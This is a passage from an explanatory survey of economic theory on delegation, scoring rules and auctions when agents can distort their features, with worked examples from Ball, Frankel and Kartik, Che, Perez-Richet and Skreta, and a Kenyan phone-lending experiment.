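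With a smaller bias, the firm also wants to let her spend less when both projects need little. A simple cap on the total would allow this, but it isn't optimal. Suppose the bias is 0.25 million per project and the cap is 3 million. Among the managers whom the cap restrains, those who want equal amounts for the two projects want a total of 3.5 million on average. The firm wants half a million less, so the cap is right for them. Those who want amounts half a million apart want a total of only 3.25 million on average. The firm would prefer 2.75 million, so the cap is too loose for them. Kleiner finds that the best contract lets the manager trade spending on one project for spending on the other at a rate that changes as she moves along the limit. The set of permitted pairs has a curved edge and isn't convex, so she may be allowed two pairs but not their average. In Frankel's normal hiring model,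 by contrast, a test point counts the same everywhere.

Some contracts also need lotteries. Suppose the manager and the firm agree about one decision, such as the layout of her office, but the firm cares little about it. The firm can make the layout uncertain whenever she asks for a larger budget. She dislikes the risk, so the larger budget becomes less attractive to her, while the firm is almost unaffected. Kleiner proves that every optimal contract uses such risk when the firm cares little enough about the decisions they agree on.

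These contracts rely on knowledge that a firm may not have. If the firm is unsure of the agent's preferences and wants the best worst-case result, linking decisions still helps. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) shows that rankings, quotas and budgets can then be optimal, because they lead every type of agent to act as if she shared the principal's preferences. A teacher who must give exactly five top grades will give them to the same five students whether she is lenient or harsh.

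If the firm instead knows the preferences but not how likely different circumstances are, linking decisions may not help it. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) proves that a principal with no prior gets its best guarantee by applying the same rule to each decision separately, provided each side's ideal action depends on the circumstances in the same way for every decision. In the worst case, all the projects may need a lot of money at once, and a manager with a fixed budget then has no project that can spare money for the others.

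## When does a score built from distortable features do as well as full commitment?

Applicants in Frankel's hiring model can't change their test results, but in practice people who know how they will be judged can often change their results. For example, a consumer can spread her spending over several credit cards, which lowers the share of available credit she uses on each but leaves her as likely to default as before. Ball models scoring when people respond this way, and shows how close a score can come to what a lender could achieve by committing to its decisions in advance.

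### How borrowers respond to the weights

In Ball's model, a lender wants to match a decision, such as the size of a loan, to a borrower's quality Q, and its loss is the squared difference between the two. The borrower wants a high decision. Each of her features has a natural level n_j, which may be informative about Q. She can raise feature j by d_j at a cost of d_j²/(2a_j), where a_j is her *distortion ability* for that feature. Only she knows her natural levels and abilities. The intermediary that builds the score, here a credit bureau, wants the lender's decisions to be accurate.

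Ball's main results cover only linear rules, in which the decision is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. If feature j has weight b_j, raising it by one more unit gains the borrower b_j and costs her d_j/a_j, so she stops at d_j = b_j · a_j. The decision is then

Y = constant + Σ b_j · n_j + D, where D = Σ b_j² · a_j.

D is the part of the decision that comes from distortion. It depends on the square of the weight because a larger weight makes borrowers distort more and also makes each unit of distortion affect the decision more.

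If D is the same for every borrower, the lender can subtract it and lose nothing. The loss comes from differences in borrowers' ability to distort. With a weight of 0.5 on a single feature, a borrower with an ability of 8 raises the feature by 4. The lender can't tell her from a borrower who has no ability to distort but whose natural level is 4 higher.

### Three levels of commitment

Under scoring, the lender sees only the score. It does at least as well as under *signalling*, where it sees every feature but can't commit to a rule in advance, because the bureau could choose to disclose every feature. The lender does at least as well again under *screening*, where it can commit, because it could copy the outcome of any score.

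Each arrangement puts a different condition on the lender's error, Q − Y. Under signalling, the error must be uncorrelated with every feature, because the lender would change the weight on any feature that was correlated with it. The weights determine how much borrowers distort their features, and the distortion determines which weights are best, so the solution is a fixed point. Ball's first theorem is that exactly one such solution exists in linear rules.

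Under scoring, the lender can't change the weights one by one. It can only respond more or less strongly to the score as a whole. Obedience therefore requires a single condition,

cov(Q − Y, Y) = 0.

Screening drops the obedience condition. To find the best committed rule, suppose the lender raises all its weights by 1 percent. The contribution of the natural levels rises by 1 percent, but D rises by about 2 percent, because the weights enter it squared. The decision therefore changes by 1 percent of Y + D, apart from a constant. At the optimum, no small change of this kind can reduce the lender's loss, so

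cov(Q − Y, Y + D) = 0.

Subtracting one condition from the other leaves cov(Q − Y, D) = 0, which means the lender's error is uncorrelated with D. Scoring does as well as screening exactly when the best committed rule satisfies this condition, because the lender would then still want to follow the rule after seeing the score. Otherwise the lender would want to depart from it, and scoring does strictly worse.

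Ball assumes that ability is uncorrelated with quality and with the natural levels. The covariance of the error with D is then minus the variance of D, so scoring matches screening only if D is the same for every borrower. He also assumes that abilities on different features are never negatively correlated, so differences in ability cannot cancel out in D. A linear score therefore does as well as the best linear commitment only if all borrowers have the same ability on every feature the rule uses. In that case, the lender needs neither a bureau nor commitment, because it can subtract the distortion and learn everything the natural levels reveal.

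### One feature, and the case for under-reacting

The size of the gap is easiest to see with one feature whose natural level is exactly the borrower's quality. Let quality and ability each have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated. With weight b, the lender's average loss is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term comes from responding too little to quality, and the second from differences in distortion. Obedience requires b + b³ = 1, while the best committed weight satisfies b + 2b³ = 1.

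| Rule | Weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1 |
| Assume nobody distorts | 1 | 1 |
| Signalling or scoring | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| Screening | 0.590 | 0.289 |

A lender that fits its rule to undistorted data gives the feature a weight of 1, and then does no better than if it had ignored the feature. If it keeps refitting the rule to the latest data, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and settles at 0.682. If the standard deviation of ability were 3 instead of 1, the weight would never settle and would end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13.

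Scoring has no advantage over signalling here, because the lender can work out the feature from any linear score the bureau builds with it. The lender can gain only by committing to put less weight on the feature than it will later want to. With a weight of 0.590, borrowers distort the feature less, so it becomes more informative and the lender would like to raise the weight to 0.74. If borrowers expected that increase, they would distort more.

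Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that this under-reaction is optimal for any imperfect correlation between quality and ability. At the fixed point, the lender is already making the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly adds very little loss. It also makes the data more informative, and for a small enough reduction, this gain exceeds the added loss. In the example, lowering the weight from 0.682 to 0.590 reduces the loss due to noisy data from 0.318 to 0.258 and adds a loss of 0.031 from underusing the data. When quality and ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is always between 79 and 100 percent of the fixed point, and it is closest to 79 percent where distortion is most severe.

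Commitment can be worth far more if ability and quality are negatively correlated. For example, the sellers most willing to buy fake reviews on an online marketplace may have the worst products. Suppose that ability falls almost one for one as quality rises, and that sellers raise their ratings by slightly more than a quarter of the weight times their ability. With a weight of 2, fake reviews halve the differences between sellers' ratings, and multiplying the ratings by 2 almost exactly restores them. But the only fixed point is a weight near 4, where fake reviews make all sellers look nearly alike, so the ratings are almost worthless.

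Committing to under-react also requires market power. If one of many banks underuses credit data, its competitors can win its good customers by using the data better. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the fixed point as the outcome of a competitive market. They suggest that college admissions based on test scores may become less accurate as colleges compete more.

### Why several features give the bureau something to do

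With several features, the lender can't work out each one from the score. Suppose the bureau sees the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of her credit that she leaves unused. The length of her history equals her quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1, and she can't distort it. The natural level of her unused credit is exactly her quality, but she can distort it, with an ability that again has a variance of 1. With weights b₁ on history and b₂ on unused credit, the loss is

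(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₁² + b₂⁴.

| Arrangement | Weight on history | Weight on unused credit | Variance of D | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 0.205 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.205 |
| Scoring | 0.285 | 0.522 | 0.074 | 0.193 |
| Screening | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.188 |

The bureau shifts weight from unused credit to history, which discourages distortion. A lender that saw both features would reverse the shift, using weights of about 0.18 and 0.65. But the lender sees only the score. The score gives history too much weight and unused credit too little, by amounts that balance, so the lender can't improve on the recommended decision. In this example, scoring gives the lender about 70 percent of what it would gain by moving from signalling to full commitment.

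A lender with full commitment would lower both weights further. The bureau can't, because the lender would scale the decision back up. If the bureau based its scores on the screening weights, the lender would react to every difference in score 9 percent more strongly than the bureau intended, and borrowers would anticipate this.

Hiding the features gains nothing, and signalling and scoring coincide, exactly when the signalling weights are proportional to the weights the lender would use if nobody could distort the features (Ball's second theorem). This condition always holds with one feature, but with several it holds only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the variances would break it.

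Ball's third and fifth theorems compare individual weights when each natural level equals quality plus an error, and errors and abilities are all uncorrelated. Whenever the best score differs from signalling, it gives at least one feature too much weight and at least one too little. Ball ranks the features by the cube of the error's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of ability. The bureau underweights most the features with the lowest ratios, because they are precise but borrowers differ widely in their ability to distort them. If all the ratios are equal, scoring gains nothing. Every weight is lower under screening than under scoring.

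The fourth theorem establishes the first section's ranking, in which more commitment means less damage from distortion, though signalling and scoring can tie. Damage is measured by the variance of D. The theorem requires that ability vary on every feature and that no combination of abilities be constant. When errors and abilities are uncorrelated, borrowers also benefit on average from the lender's commitment. The average decision is the same under scoring and screening, but borrowers spend less on distortion under screening because the weights are lower. Borrowers who are especially good at distorting may still prefer scoring.

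The gains from a good score can be very small. In the example Ball uses to illustrate his theorems, two features have equal errors, but ability varies twice as much on one as on the other. Solving his equations gives losses of 0.377 under signalling, 0.376 under scoring and 0.375 under screening. The bureau can't do better by adding noise or choosing the weights at random. As long as the average score is linear in the features, randomness doesn't change how much borrowers distort them, because borrowers care only about the average decision, and it makes the lender's decisions less accurate.

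### When ability is itself a sign of quality

A score can match full commitment in less trivial cases if distortion ability is informative about quality. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision maker who wants to match a mixture of a single feature's natural level and the person's ability, with weights of 1 − κ and κ. Suppose ability enters the feature as in Ball's model and is uncorrelated with the natural level. If κ is about 0.382, a weight of 0.618 on the feature gives the decision maker exactly what he wants, because the natural level gets a weight of 0.618 and ability gets a weight of 0.618², which is 0.382. D varies from person to person, but there is no error for it to be correlated with. The decision maker should commit to under-react if κ is lower and to over-react if it is higher.

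With one feature, scoring can equal screening only in this way, when the decision already reflects everything the natural level and ability reveal about quality. With several features, the two can coincide even though the score loses information. Suppose an employer scores applicants on an exam and a portfolio. The ability to prepare for exams is useful in the job, but the ability to embellish a portfolio isn't. Let the two natural levels and two abilities be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let

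quality = 0.25 × natural exam result + 0.5 × exam ability + 0.75 × natural portfolio.

The best committed rule gives the exam and the portfolio a weight of 0.5 each, and its loss is 0.25. An employer who saw both features would change the weights to 0.4 for the exam and 0.6 for the portfolio, but one who saw only the score would change nothing, because the score's covariance with quality equals its variance (both are 0.625). Scoring therefore does as well as screening and better than signalling, which has a loss of 0.279.

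### What the elliptical assumption does

The best linear rule under screening depends only on means, variances and covariances. Obedience is more demanding, because the lender must want to follow the recommendation at every score it might see. Ball makes this tractable by assuming that quality, natural levels and abilities follow an *elliptical distribution*. In such a distribution, equally likely combinations of values lie on ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, all with the same centre and shape. The normal distribution is elliptical but allows negative abilities, so Ball needs an elliptical distribution with a limited range.

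In the one-feature example, suppose borrowers are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2, with quality on one axis and ability on the other, so that quality and ability each have a variance of 1. Borrowers with the same distorted feature lie on a straight line across the disc, and the lender's best estimate of their quality is the quality at the line's midpoint. Different values of the feature give parallel lines whose midpoints lie on a straight line through the centre, so the best estimate is a linear function of the feature. It is also linear for any other elliptical distribution, so if the estimate is right on average and the error is uncorrelated with the score, the lender wants to obey at every score.

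If the borrowers are instead spread evenly over a square with the same variances, the midpoints no longer lie on one straight line. The covariance condition still holds with a weight of 0.682, but the lender's best estimate rises by 1 for each unit of the feature near the average and by only 0.5 further out. The lender would respond more strongly than recommended to scores near the average, and would choose less extreme decisions than recommended at the highest and lowest scores.

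Without an elliptical distribution, zero covariance between the error and D is still necessary for the best linear commitment to work as a score, but no longer sufficient. Ball's theorems don't identify the best score in that case or establish whether any useful linear score is obedient.

They also do not show that linear rules are best when the distribution is elliptical. In an appendix, Ball constructs a signalling equilibrium with one feature in which the lender gives a high decision at one exact value of the feature, a low decision at another, and a terrible decision at every other value. Every borrower moves to one of the first two values. Borrowers with higher quality, or slightly more ability, choose the higher value, so the lender learns roughly which borrowers are above average.

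In the disc example, this can reduce the loss to 0.287, compared with 0.289 under the best linear commitment, as long as every borrower has some ability. The two values must then be about 17 standard deviations of quality apart. Ball considers such equilibria unrealistic, because borrowers would need perfect control over a feature that the lender measures without error, and they couldn't refuse to take part. Still, full commitment can sometimes do better than the best linear rule, even without mechanisms that also ask borrowers to report their types.

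Ball proves that if abilities vary on every feature and no combination of them is constant, no signalling equilibrium reveals everything that borrowers' private information implies about their quality. This holds for nonlinear rules too.

### A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use data from people's phones to decide how much to lend them. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made, but not what they said or wrote. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

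The experiment had three stages. In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which showed how they normally behaved. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app made a particular guess about them, such as that they had a high income.

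Texts were much easier to change than calls. By the researchers' estimates, a reward of one US cent for each action leads to about 29 extra texts a week but fewer than two extra calls. People also differed in their ability to change their behaviour, which the theory requires for distortion to do harm. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers compared two linear rules for each prediction. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed that behaviour would stay the same. For the robust rule, they chose the weights that minimised the error after people had responded, as in screening. To predict high incomes, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only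 0.11 cents for each text, plus another 0.12 cents if it was sent in the evening.

For each prediction, the app showed some participants the formula and told others only what the formula was meant to predict. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment, in dollars, pooled over predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
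|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Formula shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust rule did slightly worse on undistorted behaviour but 13 percent better once people knew the formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the paper, estimates that showing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while the robust rule's error with the formula shown was 9.3 percent higher (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

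The evidence is weaker for some of the individual predictions. The simplified rules explained about 2 percent of the variation in income and less than 1 percent in intelligence scores, compared with 62 percent for phone activity. For income, the robust rule reduced the error from $3.87 to $3.66 when participants saw the formula, but this comparison rests on 91 and 74 weekly observations. Participants who saw the standard formula for income made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, both of which the rule rewarded, but neither change was statistically clear.

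The experiment is better evidence for anticipating distortion than for under-reacting, because its standard rule assumes that nobody distorts. That rule corresponds to the weight of 1 in the one-feature example, not to the fixed point of 0.682. In a simulation, Björkegren and colleagues also refitted a standard rule to all the data from earlier rounds. The first rules did very badly, but after a thousand rounds the average squared error had fallen to 1.96, almost as low as the robust rule's 1.94. Commitment therefore improved little on what the lender could eventually have learned, but it avoided the large early errors.

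Measuring the cost of every behaviour by experiment is expensive, but asking people may be a workable substitute. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) recalculates the robust rule using answers to hypothetical questions about how people would respond to payments. With the formula shown, the model predicts an error for income of $3.88 under the standard rule, $3.64 under the robust rule with costs from the survey, and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. For intelligence, the predicted errors of the three rules are almost identical.

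In Ball's model, borrowers know the formula and the bureau hides the features from the lender, which is different from hiding the formula from participants. Ball warns that hiding the formula from the people being scored could make decisions less accurate if they form different beliefs about it, because their distortion would then vary more. In Nairobi, participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts on average, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although these changes too could be due to chance.

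## What happens when the principal's payoff depends on the features themselves?

A lender looks at a borrower's unused credit only to predict whether she will repay, but a government that orders a bridge cares directly about the bridge's strength and completion date, which the supplier chooses. Buyers like this often publish a formula that combines the price and quality of each offer into a single score, and give the contract to the offer with the highest score. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) showed that such a score can give the buyer the optimal screening outcome, provided it rewards quality less than the buyer values it.

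### Buying from one supplier

Suppose a buyer values quality q at 2√q, and its only supplier can produce q at a cost of t × q. The supplier knows t, but the buyer knows only that t is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. If the buyer knew t, it would ask for the quality at which marginal value equals marginal cost, so 1/√q = t and q = 1/t², and it would pay the supplier exactly its cost.

If the buyer doesn't know a supplier's cost, a low-cost supplier may pose as a high-cost one. A supplier with a cost of 1.4 who takes the terms meant for a cost of 1.5 gains 0.1 for each unit of quality they require. The more quality the buyer asks of high-cost suppliers, the more rent it must leave to all those with lower costs.

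Let F(t) be the probability that the cost is at most t, and f(t) the density at t. An extra unit of quality from suppliers with cost t adds t to the cost of production, which the buyer pays with a weight of f(t). It also adds rent for all cheaper suppliers, who have a total weight of F(t). For the buyer, the unit therefore costs

t + F(t)/f(t).

This is called the *virtual cost*. In the example F(t)/f(t) = t − 1, so the virtual cost is 2t − 1 and the best quality is

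q = 1/(2t − 1)².

At t = 1.5 the buyer asks for a quality of 0.25, compared with 0.444 under full information. At t = 1 it still asks for the efficient quality of 1, because there is no cheaper supplier who could take those terms.

The buyer can get these qualities without asking for t. If it pays s(q) minus a constant, the supplier raises quality until the slope of s equals her cost. The buyer wants the supplier who picks q to be the one with t = (1 + 1/√q)/2, so it gives s that slope, which means

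s(q) = √q + q/2.

At a quality of 0.25, another unit is worth 2 to the buyer, but the score rewards it at only 1.5. The most expensive supplier would earn 1/6 under this score, so the buyer deducts 1/6 from every payment. The table compares the result with some alternatives.

| What the buyer does | Quality at t = 1.5 | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Knows t and pays the cost | 0.444 | 0.693 |
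| Pays √q + q/2 − 1/6 | 0.25 | 0.549 |
| Pays its full value less a constant, 2√q − 1/2 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| Buys a quality of 0.25 for 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.500 |

If the buyer pays full value for quality, the supplier provides the efficient quality but keeps everything she gains from having a lower cost than the worst type. In this example, the buyer would do equally well by ignoring the supplier's cost and ordering one fixed quality.

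With one supplier, the score is a price for each quality, so by the taxation principle it can achieve any outcome that a menu of qualities and payments can. The distribution of costs determines the score's shape. The formula above requires t + F(t)/f(t) to rise with t, which economists call *regularity*. Otherwise the formula would assign higher quality to a supplier with higher costs than to one with lower costs, and no payments can make both accept that.

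Suppose, for example, that only a fifth of suppliers have costs below 1.5, and that costs are spread evenly within each side of that point. The density jumps at 1.5, so the virtual cost falls there from 2 to 1.625, and the formula gives a quality of 0.25 just below 1.5 and 0.379 just above it. The buyer does best by asking for the same quality, 0.327, from every supplier with a cost between 1.375 and about 1.56. A score can still achieve this if it has a kink at a quality of 0.327, where its slope drops from about 1.56 to 1.375.

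The buyer also has to commit to its score. For a supplier with a cost of 1.5, raising quality from 0.25 to 0.444 would cost 0.29 and be worth 0.33 to the buyer, so both could gain by renegotiating once the supplier has chosen. But if suppliers expect the buyer to renegotiate, low-cost suppliers have less to lose by posing as high-cost ones.

### Several suppliers

Che's theorem is about competition, where the score also has to select the winner. The buyer scores each offer as s(q) − p, where q is quality and p is price. In a *first-score* auction, the winner delivers what she offered. In a *second-score* auction, she can choose any combination of price and quality that matches the second-highest score.

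To reach a score of S, a supplier can charge s(q) − S, which leaves her a profit of s(q) − tq − S. For any S, her profit is highest at the quality that maximises s(q) − tq, so she chooses the same quality as she would without rivals. The highest score she can offer without making a loss is 1/(2(2t − 1)).

Suppose two suppliers with costs of 1.2 and 1.5 per unit of quality compete in a second-score auction. The highest scores they can offer without making a loss are 0.357 and 0.25. The lower-cost supplier wins and delivers a quality of 0.51. She charges 0.719, which brings her score down to her rival's 0.25 and gives her a profit of 0.107.

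Ranking suppliers by score also ranks them by their value to the buyer. After production costs and rents, buying from a supplier with cost t is worth 2√q − (2t − 1)q to the buyer on average. At the quality that supplier delivers, this equals 1/(2t − 1), twice the highest score the supplier can offer without a loss. With two suppliers, the buyer's average payoff is 0.648, compared with 0.614 if it scored quality at its full value. The gain from under-rewarding quality is about 6 percent, down from 10 percent with one supplier, because the rival already limits the winner's rent.

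In this model only the winner pays for quality. If every bidder had to build a prototype first, more rivals would make each bidder less likely to recover her costs, and the best quality would no longer be independent of the number of bidders.

A ranking is also enough only if the buyer's payoff is proportional to each type's chance of winning. *Reduced Forms* (2026) extends the theory of optimal auctions to cases where the payoff is concave in that chance, so that each further percentage point is worth less. Always giving the contract or good to the highest-scoring bidder may then favour the strongest types too much. In regular cases, the optimum uses what the paper calls a *fractional score allocation*, in which only the highest-scoring bidder can receive the good. She receives it with a probability that depends on her type, and otherwise the auctioneer keeps it.

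For example, suppose two bidders have types u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the auctioneer's payoff from giving type u the good with probability x is ux − 0.625x². If the higher type always gets the good, type u receives it with probability u. But the auctioneer's payoff is largest when this probability is 0.8u, so it should give the good to the higher type four times in five and otherwise keep it. This raises its payoff by about 7 percent. No ranking of the bidders can achieve this, because the auctioneer would always give the good away. Adding a minimum score would let it keep the good sometimes, but only by excluding the lowest types.

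### When suppliers differ in more than one way

In Che's model, a supplier's quality reveals her cost, and her cost determines her price, so all offers lie on a single curve of price against quality. Real offers are more scattered because suppliers may differ both in their fixed costs and in what they spend on each additional unit of quality. Asker and Cantillon (2008) point out that the cheapest supplier of a basic version may not be the cheapest supplier of a better one, and they work out how suppliers bid in that case.

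Suppose a supplier has a private fixed cost a as well as a private unit cost t. Her profit from reaching a score of S is s(q) − tq − a − S. Let k be the largest value of s(q) − tq − a, which is again the highest score she can reach without a loss. If she chooses the best q, her profit is k − S, so she bids as she would in an ordinary auction for an object worth k to her. Her bid therefore depends on her two costs only through k.

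This reduction depends on the form of the score. If the buyer scored quality divided by price, a supplier's best quality could depend on the score she needed to reach, and a single number would not be enough to describe her. The reduction also requires suppliers' costs to be independent. Otherwise a supplier could infer something about her rivals from her own costs, and two suppliers with the same k might bid differently.

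The buyer loses information when a supplier's fixed and unit costs are reduced to the single number k. Suppose one supplier has a fixed cost of 0.25 and a unit cost of 1, and another has no fixed cost and a unit cost of 1.5. Under the score √q + q/2, both have a k of 0.25 and submit the same bid, but the first delivers a quality of 1 and the second a quality of 0.25. At equal scores the buyer gains 0.125 more from the first, because the score under-rewards quality. The buyer could reward high quality more, but if suppliers with many other combinations of costs might bid, that would also change the quality they offer and the rent they keep. A buyer with full commitment could consider both costs when choosing a winner.

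Scoring therefore no longer always reaches the optimum. According to *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010), Laffont and Tirole (1987) and Che found the best way to buy when suppliers differ in one dimension. Asker and Cantillon extend the analysis to several dimensions, using American state highway repairs as an illustration. They find that scoring auctions often come close to the optimal mechanism, and that they do better than bargaining. Bargaining lets the buyer adapt the product more freely to one supplier, but competition lowers prices by more than that flexibility is worth.

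### When the principal decides instead of paying

Colleges and housing offices usually can't use prices to separate applicants, and the features they see may be false. An applicant's problem still resembles a supplier's, because she chooses what to submit at a cost that depends on what only she knows. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) ask when the principal can base its decision on the submitted score alone.

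In their model, an applicant's type consists of her *natural score*, which is what she gets without cheating, and her soft information, such as her tastes or needs. Submitting a different score may be costly, but she can misreport her soft information freely. In the most general mechanism, she reports her whole type, and the principal then tells her which score to submit, possibly choosing it at random. The outcome can depend on her report as well as her score. In a *score-based mechanism*, she submits only a score.

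The score is enough if the mechanism never picks its requests at random and both sides' payoffs satisfy a separability assumption. Write x for the decision, a for the submitted score and t for the type. The applicant's payoff must have the form

β(a, t) · v(x) − c(a, t),

and the principal's must have the form

w(a, t) · r(x, a) + y(a, t) · v(x) + ℓ(a, t),

where β and w are positive. All types then agree on which decisions are better and by how much relative to one another, though they may care about them more or less strongly and have different costs. The principal may care about the submitted score in almost any way. But among decisions that applicants like equally, its ranking must not depend on the applicant's type.

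To see why this is enough, suppose a mechanism asks two types for the same score but gives them different lotteries over decisions. Each type could claim to be the other and still submit the same score, so the average of v must be the same under both lotteries. Swapping one lottery for the other therefore changes the average of r but not the principal's second term, y · v. Since w is positive, the principal prefers the same lottery for both types, and it can give them both that lottery and ignore their reports. Other types have no new reason to submit this score, because the average of v hasn't changed.

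Buying from one supplier fits these forms, with quality as the submitted score and the payment as the decision. The buyer's direct interest in quality goes into the term ℓ, which the argument doesn't change. So a principal who values a feature directly doesn't, for that reason alone, need more than a score.

Separability fails if the principal wants to match decisions to types. Suppose a college can offer grants or laboratory places. All students value the two equally, but the college wants to give the laboratory places to future scientists. Students who submit the same score have no reason to lie about their plans, so the college gains by asking about them. It can't gain this way when there are only two possible decisions, such as admitting or rejecting, because the average of v then determines the probability of admission, and lotteries with the same average are identical.

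### A college that minds cheating

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that random requests can still matter when there are only two decisions. In their example, a college faces four equally likely kinds of applicant. Every applicant gains 1 from being admitted and loses 1 from faking a different score.

| Applicant | Value to the college if admitted |
|---|---|
| Low score, likes football | 3 |
| Low score, doesn't like football | −1 |
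| High score, doesn't like football | 2 |
| High score, likes football | 4 |

The college wants to admit everyone except the low scorer who doesn't like football. If it cares only about whom it admits, it can accept all high scores and reject all low ones. The low-scoring football fan then fakes a high score and gets in, while the other low scorer reports honestly and is rejected. The college's average payoff is 2.25, the most it could get if it knew every applicant's type. It doesn't need to commit to this rule, because it wants to admit those who submit high scores and reject those who submit low ones.

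This success is fragile, though, because it depends on the assumption that each low scorer does what suits the college. Both would lose exactly as much by faking as they would gain from admission, so they are indifferent between faking and not. The college's payoff would be 2 if both faked and 1.5 if neither did.

Now suppose the college also dislikes the effort that goes into cheating. Let c be the low-scoring fan's expected cost of cheating, and suppose the college's average payoff falls by c²/6. Under the simple rule c = 1, so the rule is worth 2.25 − 1/6 = 2.083. The college can do slightly better by asking applicants what they like. If a low scorer says she likes football, the college asks her for a high score with probability 3/4 and for her true score otherwise, and admits her if she submits what it asked for. If a low scorer says she doesn't like football, the college lets her submit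 her true score and admits her with probability 1/4.

Both low scorers expect a payoff of 0.25 whatever they say, so they have no reason to lie. To see where the three quarters comes from, let p be the chance that the college asks the fan to fake. It must then admit the other low scorer with probability 1 − p, or she would claim to like football. The college's payoff is

2.25 − (1 − p)/4 − p²/6,

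which is largest at p = 3/4 and equals 2.094.

A score alone can't do this. If the college gives low scores any chance of admission, both low scorers strictly prefer honesty to faking, and the college has to treat them alike. Its best payoff without reports is 2.083. The better mechanism also requires commitment, because the college must sometimes admit an applicant who has reported that she is the one it doesn't want.

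The gain is only half a percent, and it depends on how the college's loss varies with c. If the loss were proportional to c, the best p would be 0 or 1, so the college would either admit everyone or use the simple rule, both of which depend only on the score.

### When honest scores are best

A principal may want no applicant to cheat. It then asks each applicant for their natural score, so its requests are never random, and under separability soft information has no further use. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) look for the best such rule when a principal awards identical prizes free of charge.

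The principal may care about faked scores for reasons other than the mistakes they cause. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal in Germany in which transplant providers manipulated the allocation of livers. According to Bolton (2018), organ donations fell by 20 to 40 percent afterwards.

A rule is *falsification-proof* if faking a higher score never raises an applicant's chance of a prize by more than the cost of faking it. A simple pass mark is not falsification-proof, because someone just below it could gain a prize by faking very little. The best rule depends on how the cost grows with the number of points faked. Suppose natural scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, giving a prize to someone with natural score s is worth s to the principal, and adding x points costs the applicant log₂(1 + x), measured in prizes. Each further point adds less to the cost than the last, as when an applicant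 has to set up a fraud before she can use it.

If the principal cares only about who gets the prizes, it can set a pass mark of 1. An applicant with a score of 0 is just willing to fake one point, so everyone above 0 passes and everyone below 0 fails. The principal gets the ideal allocation, worth 0.5 per applicant, but every applicant with a score between 0 and 1 has to cheat to pass.

The best falsification-proof rule gives no prizes below −0.5 and a certain prize above 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, the chance of a prize is

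½[1 + log₂(1 + 2s)],

and someone equally far below 0 gets one minus that chance. An applicant at −0.25 has a chance of 0.21 and one at 0.25 has a chance of 0.79. The difference is exactly what it would cost the first to pose as the second. The rule rises fastest near 0, where the principal most wants to tell people apart.

| Natural score | Applicant's payoff with a pass mark of 1 | Applicant's payoff under the honest rule |
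|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Average over all scores | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The allocation is worth 0.491 under the honest rule, so the principal loses less than 2 percent of its value, while applicants gain 39 percent. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, when costs have such economies of scale, the honest rule never makes an applicant worse off than the rule that is best for allocation alone. The gains can be larger. With scores from −3 to 2 and two different cost functions, applicants' average payoff rises by 144 and 209 percent in the most favourable cases, while the allocation loses 6.25 and 4.4 percent of its value.

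They also give a condition under which the honest rule is the best of all rules, including those that rely on cheating. Suppose the principal puts a weight of ζ on applicants' payoffs and ξ on the harm that cheating does to others, measured by the cost of cheating. In the example, the condition is that faking ζ + ξ points costs at least as much as a prize is worth, which means ζ + ξ must be at least 1. When ζ is positive, the principal also lowers the score at which it considers a prize worthwhile from 0 to −ζ.

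The reason is easiest to see when ζ is zero. Faking helps the principal only by improving the allocation, and one more unit spent on faking can improve it by at most the value of a prize at the pass mark, which is 1. If that unit causes at least 1 unit of harm, the principal is better off without it. For the same reason, the condition is easier to meet when the score is only a weak guide to who deserves a prize. If the value of a prize rose only half as fast with the score, weights adding up to 0.5 would be enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the honest rule may be best for smaller weights too.

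The result doesn't hold when the cost of faking grows at an increasing rate. Under the best falsification-proof rule, the chance of a prize can then rise with the score only as fast as the cost of the first small step of faking. With quadratic costs, like those of the borrowers in the previous section, that step costs almost nothing, so a principal that insists on honest scores must give everyone the same chance of a prize. It can use the scores only if it tolerates some faking.
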